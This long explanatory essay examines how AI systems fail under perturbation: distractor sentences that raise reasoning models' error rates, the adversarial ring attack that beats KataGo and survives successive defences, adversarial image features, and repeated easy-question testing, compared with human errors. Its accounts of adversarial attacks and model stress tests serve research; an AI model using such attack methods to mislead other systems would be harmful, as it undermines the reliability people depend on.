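One of the three sentences was "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." The researchers added it to a question that asks for the probability of getting at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. At least eight of the other ten flips must be heads, so the answer is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 = 7/128. With the sentence about cats added, V3 answered 7/32.

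Rajeev and colleagues then added each sentence to 225 new problems and tested R1 and a smaller Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. They reported the results mainly as multiples of each model's ordinary error rate. The table converts these to approximate error rates, assuming the sentences are in the same order in the results as in the examples.

| Added sentence | R1, multiple | R1, errors | Smaller model, multiple | Smaller model, errors |
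|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5% | 1 | 2.8% |
| Advice to save 20% of your earnings | 1.7 | 2.6% | 1.94 | 5.5% |
| Cats sleep for most of their lives | 1.0 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 3.0% | 1.24 | 3.5% |
| Wrong with any of the three | 3.0 | 4.5% | 2.83 | 8.0% |

The study's best-known claim is that such sentences triple the error rate. For R1, the rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent, or from about three problems to about ten. But in the last row the model has three chances to go wrong, compared with one on the original problem. If errors were independent, three attempts at an unaltered problem would produce at least one error 1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4 percent of the time for R1, and about 8 percent of the time for the smaller model. Errors usually cluster on the harder problems, which would lower these figures, so the sentences may have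 had some effect, but the tripling is poor evidence for it.

The results for single sentences are a fairer comparison. If the order is right, the remark about cats had no effect on R1, although the study's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 had the largest effect on R1, but it is not really irrelevant, because it suggests an answer. In one geometry problem whose answer is 61, R1 made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and settled on 175 because "the problem suggests the answer could be around 175". R1 reasoned badly there, but it was following a hint rather than failing to ignore trivia.

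The sentences also made some answers longer. R1's answers more than doubled in length 16.2 percent of the time, and o1's did so 9.9 percent of the time. The length of a model's thinking varies even when it answers the same question twice, so some of these increases would have happened anyway.

A later version of the study covered more models, and SafetyNews, a New Zealand trade publication, reports that the sentences increased the odds of a wrong answer by up to 700 percent. That figure means little without the model's starting error rate. An error rate of 0.5 percent would rise to about 4 percent, and one of 5 percent would rise to about 30 percent.

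### A ring of stones

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, has a much clearer weak point. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The program also searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches for each move.

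Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could predict KataGo's replies using a fixed copy of its network. The first version won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early under a scoring rule for computer Go. The researchers then blocked that trick and trained a new adversary with about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

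The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits per move, which can take more than an hour, KataGo lost 72 percent of 50 games.

The adversary is not good at Go and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

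People had used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. It had apparently almost never come up in ordinary play, so its discovery hardly changes the estimate of how well KataGo plays ordinary opponents. But the discovery lowers the estimate of how well KataGo judges rings, because KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of a game it was losing, often until one move before the capture.

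### Defences that stopped the last attack

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some of its training games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

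Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might lead it to judge groups by a local method that fails on large ones, so the researchers trained a new program around a vision transformer, which does not have this restriction. The table shows how often adversaries beat each defence.

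| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
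| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves it forbids.

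The defences did help. Attacks required more computing power, and a new adversary that won 81 percent of games at 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that they could easily stop any fixed attack but could always train another that worked, often with a small fraction of the computing power spent on the defended program. Most of the new attacks again used rings. The shapes inside the rings differed in ways that made little difference to a human defender, but KataGo's training against one kind of ring did not carry over well to the next.

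The vision transformer also lost games, which suggests that the convolutional network did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that training by self-play did. A program that always plays an opponent with the same weakness never loses because of it, so training does little to correct it.

### Patterns that are real but invisible to people

Searching for weak points in neural networks became well known through adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gives a different answer. Many researchers regarded them as quirks of the network, caused by chance features of the training images or by the enormous number of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the classifier was responding to real patterns in the images.

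They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from an image x, such as how furry it looks. For a choice between two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and robust if it still does so after an adversary makes the most harmful change δ from a permitted set of small changes,

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features are useful for classifying ordinary images but are not robust, because a tiny change to an image can make them indicate the wrong class. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier uses these features along with features such as ears and tails.

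To test this, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. For example, they altered an image of a dog imperceptibly until a classifier labelled it a cat, then gave it the label "cat". They did the same with other images and trained a new classifier on this collection, in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. They then tested the new classifier on ordinary images with correct labels.

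The second classifier got 63.3 percent of the ordinary images right, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. If the alterations had only exploited quirks of the first classifier, the second should have learned nothing from them about real cats. The researchers had chosen each wrong label at random, and a little visible information about the right class may have leaked in. In a stricter version, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. Learning from a dog's visible shape would then lower the classifier's test score, but it still got 43.7 percent right.

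This is good evidence that the alterations contain information about the classes. It also explains why an image that fools one network often fools another, since both may have learned the same hidden features. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "human" phenomenon. The classifier uses the available evidence well, and the result looks absurd only because people consider images that look the same to be the same.

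On this view, an adversarial failure can reflect a different competence rather than a lack of one. But the features a classifier uses to identify a cat are not what make it a cat. An adversary can reverse them without changing the cat, so relying on them is still fairly close to pattern matching, even though the patterns are real.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the classifier's evidence is less strange than it seems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are as useful as natural ones. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues had already acknowledged that some adversarial examples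 do not depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights.

### Whether a player who understood could lose this way

The defence that a model is using real features hidden from people is weaker for Go than for images. Whether two images count as the same depends partly on how people see, but the rules of Go determine who has won. When KataGo estimates a 99 percent chance of winning a game it is about to lose, its estimate is wrong by the standard it was trained on.

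The ring attack exploits a Go program's errors in judging which stones are in danger, a basic skill that amateurs learn. Critics can therefore argue that a player who understood the position could not lose this way. Tseng and colleagues write that leading programs fail to represent ring shapes, even after training on many examples where the shape decides the game.

One difficulty with this argument is that no human player has faced the same test. The adversary was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as it needed, and could query the copy for its move in any position. Human champions might also have weak points that such a search would reveal, just as some altered images can sway people as well as classifiers. People also adapt after a surprising defeat, which KataGo's fixed network could not do.

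The failed defences are harder to explain away than the original defeat. A novice who has heard how the attack works can defend against its variants, but KataGo was trained on a great many examples and still lost to the next variant. This suggests that it lacks a general grasp of rings. It does not show that KataGo lacks a grasp of Go, because it plays better than any human in positions without this feature, including new ones.

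The network does respond to something about the ring. Wang and colleagues compared its activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar in the earlier layers but differed sharply in a few places at layer 26. The network may judge groups by a method that works for nearly all shapes but fails on rings, which would explain both its strength and its defeats.

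### Irrelevant text and the models of 2026

Unlike the work above, *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) measured how often irrelevant text misleads current language models when nobody has searched for the most harmful wording. The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words, made of random letters, before questions from four standard tests. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without, with the models' thinking off or at its lowest setting.

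Average accuracy barely moved for the best models. It changed by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any of the four tests. But an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. If accuracy falls from 90 to 40 percent on one question and rises from 40 to 90 on another, the average stays the same. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured

(1/N) Σᵢ |Δᵢ|,

where Δᵢ is the change in accuracy on question *i* and N is the number of questions. They also calculated the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Repeated attempts differ by chance even without added text, so they estimated how large both measures would be from chance alone and subtracted that. The table shows the results on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, in percentage points after the first column of figures.

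| Model | Accuracy without added text | Average change | Average size of change | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Zhang and colleagues found no relation between how ambiguous a question was and how much the added text affected it. This makes it unlikely that the models were finding a reasonable use for the text, as they may have done with the small kiwis. The models also had trouble with different questions, so an adversary could not assume that a question one model struggled with would be hard for another. The added text had a somewhat larger effect on questions that a model already answered inconsistently.

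Improvements from adding random letters are as informative as losses. The letters contain nothing that could help with a question, so a model that does better after reading them must already have been able to find the answer, at least some of the time. Its failures on those questions without the letters were failures of performance. The losses may have the same explanation, but a model that answers correctly only with certain surrounding text is still unreliable in practice.

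Thinking helped a good deal. When the researchers prompted the older GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its loss on the worst tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Even a little thinking brought GPT-5.4 close to GPT-5.5. With a lot of thinking, GPT-5.4 made hardly any of the calculation errors that the added text had caused, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

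Text that resembles useful information may be harder to ignore than random letters. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distracting material easily misleads models, and offers as a remedy training examples with distractors that range from random documents to passages chosen to look relevant. This training may protect models less well against new kinds of distractors, since training KataGo against known attacks in Go protected it from those attacks but much less from new ones.

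Researchers can measure how far a weak point extends by testing similar inputs. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a case that involves no added text. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. The researchers tried a grid of small sums, and Haiku rejected most of them, with exceptions where the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake in a patchier pattern.

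## Easy questions asked again and again

Haiku rejected 5 + 8 = 13 and made the same mistake on most other small sums, so anyone who tried a few would notice. A mistake that a model makes once in 30 attempts is much easier to miss. In most tests, the model answers each question once, and the result is reported as the share of correct answers. A score of 97 percent could mean either that the model always fails the same 3 percent of the questions or that it occasionally fails any of them.

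Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, repeatedly put very easy questions to 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the front mugs have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The text-only questions include basic arithmetic, rules for manipulating symbols, and strict instructions about format.

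*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family of questions as an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. The models answered each question six times, without web search or code execution.

### Three ways to count success

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of its other attempts. The exam's basic measures are then

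pass@1 = p,  pass@4 = 1 − (1 − p)⁴,  pass⁴ = p⁴.

A model that is right three times in four has an accuracy of 75 percent on a single attempt, a 99.6 percent chance of at least one success in four attempts, and a 32 percent chance of four successes out of four. The same model therefore looks almost perfect on the second measure and poor on the third.

Kelly and colleagues also apply the last two measures to whole families. Family pass@4 credits success at least once, which they treat as the ceiling of a model's capability. Family pass⁴, their measure of reliability, requires a model to answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The usual way to estimate pass⁴ from six attempts is to take every possible set of four and calculate the share with no errors. With one error in six attempts, that share is 5/15, so a single wrong answer can reduce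 a family's credit by two-thirds.

The five best models got between 96 and 98 percent of single attempts right, and all five solved every family at least once (family pass@4). On average, they solved only 85.8 percent of families every time (family pass⁴), ranging from 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored lower, at 73.7 percent. The weakest of the 18 models solved almost every family at least once, but only 18.6 percent every time.

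### Slips, gaps and weak spots

A family requires 16 correct answers. If a model had a 97 percent chance of answering any question correctly on each independent attempt, it would get all 16 right about 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models averaged 85.8 percent, much higher than random slips at that rate would produce. Their average is close to 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent, but that is the chance of answering a single question correctly on all four attempts.

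Each row of the table describes an invented model with 97 percent accuracy on single attempts, but the models make their errors in different places.

| Where the errors occur | Question right at least once in 4 | Question right 4 times in 4 | Family right 16 times in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question, 3% of the time | about 100% | 89% | 61% |
| 3% of questions, always, each in a different family | 97% | 97% | 88% |
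| 3% of families, always | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 6% of questions, half the time, each in a different family | 99.6% | 94% | 78% |
| 6% of families, half the time | 99.6% | 94% | 94% |

For single questions, a figure near 89 percent would therefore suggest that errors are spread evenly across questions, while a figure near 97 percent would suggest that the model always fails certain questions. A figure clearly below 89 percent would be strange. Differences in difficulty can only raise the result, because the average of p⁴ across questions is never less than the fourth power of the average *p*. A real shortfall would mean that an error on one attempt made success on another more likely, which has no obvious explanation.

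If errors were spread evenly, even 98 percent accuracy would give a family score of only 72 percent, lower than any of the top five scored. The top five's errors must therefore be concentrated on particular questions or families.

By Faisal's figures, Astra got 97.8 percent of single attempts right, so 2.2 percent of its answers were wrong. If no family contained more than one question that Astra ever got wrong, its highest possible score would be about 91.2 percent. It would get that score by always failing the same 2.2 percent of questions, about 12 of the 544, and never failing any others, which would lose it 12 families. Astra scored 92.4 percent, so in some families it must have had trouble with more than one variant. Its errors therefore depended partly on what the variants had in common, such as the skill they test.

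Astra solved every family at least once, so these errors don't show complete inability either. If one success anywhere in a family counts as solving it, a model could still fail a particular variant every time. But the results best fit weak spots, which are kinds of question that a model often gets wrong but sometimes gets right.

### Thinking helps less with pictures

Errors in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the two largest groups are misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31 percent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23 percent.

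Part of the reason is that the exam contains more picture questions (316) than text-only questions (228). But if picture questions were no harder, they would account for only about 58 percent of the errors. Based on these figures, the models' error rate was at least about twice as high on picture questions.

Kelly and colleagues also found that extra thinking helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One likely explanation is that the visual error happens before the thinking starts. A network first converts a picture into numbers, and if those numbers don't record which mugs are steaming, further reasoning can't recover that information. In a text question, everything the model needs is still in its context, so it can recheck the details as it reasons.

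This makes most of the exam's failures weaker evidence about judgment than they first seem. When someone misreads a distant sign, we normally conclude that they have poor eyesight, not that they don't understand colours or letters. A model that miscounts mugs may understand the question but have bad information about the picture. The failures on text questions are harder to explain this way, but they are a minority, and thinking does more to reduce them.

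Better vision would still not fix a model's failure to notice when it can't see something clearly. A person who can't make out a sign usually realises it and says so or moves closer. The exam grades only whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell a clear view from a doubtful one.

### Questions chosen because models had failed them

The exam's questions are not a sample of what people ordinarily ask. Kelly and colleagues started from popular social media posts that showed new models making elementary errors. They used these and other sources to assemble 500 trial questions, sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds, and then wrote new questions for each kind. A new question had to meet three conditions:

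1. It tested only one skill.
2. At least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.
3. Reviewers judged that it was simple to explain, that people could solve it without special training, and that it had "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

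This produced 321 questions, and the final exam has 136 families, each built around one such question.

The second condition rules out any estimate of how common these failures are. The researchers discarded every question that all five models answered correctly on all 20 attempts, so the exam would look the same whether they had to write two easy questions or a thousand to find one that caused an error. The failure rates on families, 7.6 percent for Astra and 19.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, therefore don't show how likely either model is to fail an everyday request.

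The exam can measure how persistent a failure is once someone has found it. A question might have qualified through a single fluke, since a model that is wrong 3 percent of the time has about a 46 percent chance of making at least one error in 20 attempts. Repeating the question and varying it separates flukes from lasting weak spots. The researchers chose the questions in May and June 2026 and then tested newer models such as Astra, so the exam also gives some idea of whether a weakness persists in later models.

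The choice of the five models may also have affected the ranking. Two came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If newer models share weaknesses with older ones from the same developer, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude than for GPT. Astra's lead is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's models are more reliable in general.

The questions are also slightly harder than their descriptions suggest. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. The best models scored 96 to 98 percent, although their scores also cover the variants.

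### Being able to do something and being reliable at it

A model that answers a question correctly three times in four has, in some sense, the ability to answer it. A single correct answer is weaker evidence of that ability when the model could easily have guessed it. If a model can't tell whether there are three, four or five mugs and picks a number at random, it will be right at least once in four attempts about 80 percent of the time, so one correct count is not good evidence that it can count them. A random guess at the colours of five letters on a neon sign, with six possible colours for each, would be right once in 7,776 attempts, so one correct answer is good evidence that the model can read them.

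When a model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, and the correct answers are unlikely to be guesses, that is evidence that it has at least some competence, meaning the ability to do the task. But that competence may not be very useful. Someone who needs the answer doesn't know which attempt was wrong, and even rare errors add up over a long task.

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers can make an unreliable ability reliable by correcting occasional errors. If a model is right 75 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 90 percent of the time. But voting makes results worse on questions where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If it gives that answer 75 percent of the time and the right one otherwise, the majority will be wrong about 90 percent of the time.

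Consistency is also easy to get without any gain in ability. Developers can remove most of the variation between attempts by making a model always choose its most probable token. On a question with a one-token answer, a model that was right three times in four would then always be right, and one that was right one time in four would always be wrong. Pass⁴ doesn't reward consistency by itself, because it requires every answer to be correct.

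### Jagged ability

Researchers call a system's ability jagged when it does very well at some tasks and fails at others that seem similar or easier. Kelly and colleagues trace the related phrase "jagged frontier" to work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in 2023 and by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024.

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026), Melanie Mitchell writes that people who have one skill often have similar ones, but that this is not true of AI. She attributes the difference partly to how language models learn. People seek out information, act on the world and care about the consequences, while a model learns mainly by predicting text. She concludes that if models have any internal picture of the world, it is not like ours.

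Unevenness alone would not justify that conclusion. A pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't count mugs, and this puzzles nobody because we don't expect the two abilities to go together. Unevenness is surprising only when we judge it by what people find easy. The exam also exaggerates it, since its designers looked for weaknesses and kept the most absurd ones.

Mitchell's stronger evidence is that models fail on close variants of questions they can answer. On the exam, Astra got all 16 answers right in more than nine families out of ten, and its errors clustered within families, so success on one variant was a good guide to success on the others. The weakest model got all 16 right in fewer than one family in five, and getting at least one right was a very poor guide to getting the rest right. On these narrow skills, the best models of late 2026 are much less jagged than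 Mitchell's description suggests, although the exam doesn't test whether skill at counting mugs predicts other skills.

The Yale Review essay also describes a problem that repetition can't detect. In 2018, researchers reported that a network trained to recognise malignant skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph included a ruler, because rulers often appeared in pictures of malignant lesions. Such a network could give the right answer every time on a family of four photographs if the malignant ones included a ruler and the others didn't. Mitchell recommends control experiments like those psychologists use with babies and animals to rule out such explanations. For the lesions, that would mean removing the ruler and checking whether the answer changes.

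## Whether people fail in the same ways

Control experiments like the ones Mitchell recommends have also exposed many errors in healthy adults. The first premise of the argument that a brittle failure shows a lack of understanding is that a system that understood the task would not fail on this version of it. If people who plainly understand a task fail in the same way, that premise is false as it stands.

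The reversal curse has only a partial human parallel. People recite sequences such as the alphabet more easily forwards, but after learning pairs of unrelated words they often recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. GPT-3 could give the name for nearly every description in a list but scored zero when asked for the descriptions, which would not normally happen with a person.

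### Practised methods and unnoticed mistakes

A closer parallel comes from puzzles that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942. The solver has three jars of different sizes and must measure out a target amount of water. The problems below come from *Mind the Trap*, a later study that used his method.

| Stage | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Target | B − A − 2C | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
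| Practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | Works | None |
| Test | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | Works | A − C |
| Final | 14 | 39 | 8 | 6 | Gives 9 | A − C |

After several practice problems, people keep using the long method on the test problems, even though a single subtraction would solve them. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who have practiced take longer to solve the final kind of problem, or never solve it. When they think aloud while looking for another method, they keep starting with the wrong jar. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for an attitude or setting.

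Nobody concludes from this that the participants can't subtract. A model that answers the altered cowboy riddle by saying the horse is called Friday makes a similar mistake, which alone doesn't show that the model can't count days.

People also overlook false premises. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", often even when they know the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* considers the explanation that people expect a question to have an answer, as Grice's account of conversation suggests. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* attributes the error to a habit of settling for a "good enough" reading of a sentence. Either explanation might also apply to the models that did the arithmetic in a problem with an impossible premise.

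### Logic with familiar and unfamiliar content

In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and people are asked which they must turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The correct choices are D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 3 could. Most people choose D, but they choose 3 much more often than 7. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, although the logic is the same.

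In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave new versions of this task to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess would be right one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15 percent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people, and familiar content helped them even more.

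People and models also judged whether arguments were valid. One argument was that all students read, some people who read also write essays, and therefore some students write essays. The conclusion sounds true but doesn't follow, because the essay writers might all be non-students. Both groups tended to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Individual problems that were hard for people also tended to be hard for models, and models were less confident on the ones that people took longer to answer.

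Lampinen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the abstract card problems right. Mathematicians understand "if … then" as well as anyone, so this is a clear counterexample to the first premise.

The similarity is weaker evidence that models reason as people do. On the card task, people mostly chose the two cards named in the rule. Models made this mistake less often, and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule. The models may also have copied human errors from their training text. Or people and models may have independently learned to rely on what is usually true, because doing so usually helps.

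*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes some evidence about the cause inside language models. In the research it covers, models formed a general mechanism for judging such arguments, whatever their subject, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the network could override it. Such a model would have a sound method and still give the wrong answer when the conclusion conflicted with what it had learned about the world.

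### Images shown for 63 milliseconds

Adversarial images, which had seemed to be a weakness only of machines, can also mislead people who see them briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They fitted ten image classifiers with a filter that blurs images roughly as the human eye does, then altered pictures until the classifiers mislabelled them, for example labelling cats as dogs. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed a button for cat or dog. Other sessions used spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage.

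An alteration might cause errors simply by making a picture harder to see. To check for this, the researchers also added the same alterations upside down, which damaged the picture about as much but hardly ever changed the answers of two further classifiers. People were less accurate with the adversarial alteration than with the upside-down one in 61 of 91 sets of results, counting each type of session separately. In another condition, the picture showed neither of the options people could choose. For example, an aeroplane was altered so that the classifiers would label it a dog. People chose the option favoured by the alteration more often than they would have by chance.

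The effect largely depended on the time limit. The alterations were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the animal. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing lets the brain send signals back to earlier stages of vision, which their classifiers could not do. But they acknowledge that people might be just as vulnerable to other attacks that can't be found by searching on such classifiers.

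### The same altered problems for people and models

Few tests have given people and models the same altered problems. Fascendini and colleagues did so with riddles, and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) did so with analogies in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In a typical problem, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way, to "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell also invented alphabets in which some letters had swapped places or symbols replaced the letters. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75 percent across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45 percent. People's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the alphabet was unfamiliar. On the hardest problems both did badly, with people at 26 percent and GPT-4 at 20 percent.

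A second test used grids of digits with one blank to fill in. The table gives percentages correct.

| | Original grids | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

In the original grids, the blank was always at the bottom right. GPT-4 did better than people on these, but its score fell 33 points when the blank moved, even though it located the blank correctly all nine times in a separate check. The symbols, which look like a bigger change, made almost no difference.

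Lewis and Mitchell were testing work by Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had concluded that models can reason by analogy. The three replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), arguing that an invented alphabet forces a model to count letters to find their positions, which language models do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run its own code, it did about as well as people on these problems.

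But the version with code could also write out its reasoning, while the researchers had told the version without code to give only the answer. The improvement might come from the extra writing rather than from better counting. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that models were usually right when asked directly which letter came next in an invented alphabet. The counting explanation does not cover the grids, which don't involve finding a letter's place in a list.

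*Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested people and language models on altered versions of problems that people often get wrong by answering too quickly. Both had to show their working. In one original problem, the number of infected people in a city doubles every day and everyone is infected after six days, so half the city is infected after five. In the altered version, the number rises by the same amount each day, so half the city is infected after about three. This kind of change lowered the average accuracy of five models from 86.8 to 12.5 percent, while people did better because the new problems were easier. On another set, the models' accuracy fell from 99.1 to 1.5 percent and people's fell by 14 percentage points. The reasoning model o1-preview did well when only the numbers changed but solved only 10 percent of the problems whose logic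 had changed, and 82.5 percent of its wrong answers matched the original problem's answer.

The models and the people also made different kinds of errors. When only the numbers in a problem changed, more than 90 percent of the models' errors came from wrong steps, whereas 82 percent of the people's errors were slips in arithmetic, which they blamed on tiredness. But the human group was just five researchers from the same laboratory, each of whom answered a fifth of the problems. The study can't show how most people would do, because each problem had only one human answer and researchers are probably better at mathematics than most people.

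In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 medical questions to provoke the Einstellung effect. In one, a patient takes a drug that often leads to bleeding in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. Five doctors averaged 66 percent, and DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, scored 52 percent. The doctors' score is low for questions that reviewers considered reasonable for a new medical graduate, which fits a remark in *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* that most of doctors' errors do not come from inadequate medical knowledge. *MedEinst* (2026) reports that reasoning models still show the effect when diagnosing patients.

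There were 20 questions, out of 100, that a majority of the doctors got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51 percent on those 20, almost exactly its score on the whole test. If the model tended to make the same mistakes as the doctors, it should have done worse on them. Twenty questions are too few to be sure, but this suggests that people and models with similar scores can have quite different weaknesses.

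### What a fair comparison requires

In the grid test, people solved an example, saw its solution, and then had several minutes to work. GPT-4 got no example and was instructed in the prompt to give only the answer, as briefly as possible. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that differences like these can make two systems with the same competence perform differently.

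The psychologist Chaz Firestone takes the remedy from research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats than at one that rests on something. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, as the eye-like filter did, or giving people machine limits. For example, some image classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they can't answer "none of these". When people had to choose from the same kinds of labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much this shows, though agreement was also above chance in its re-analysis.

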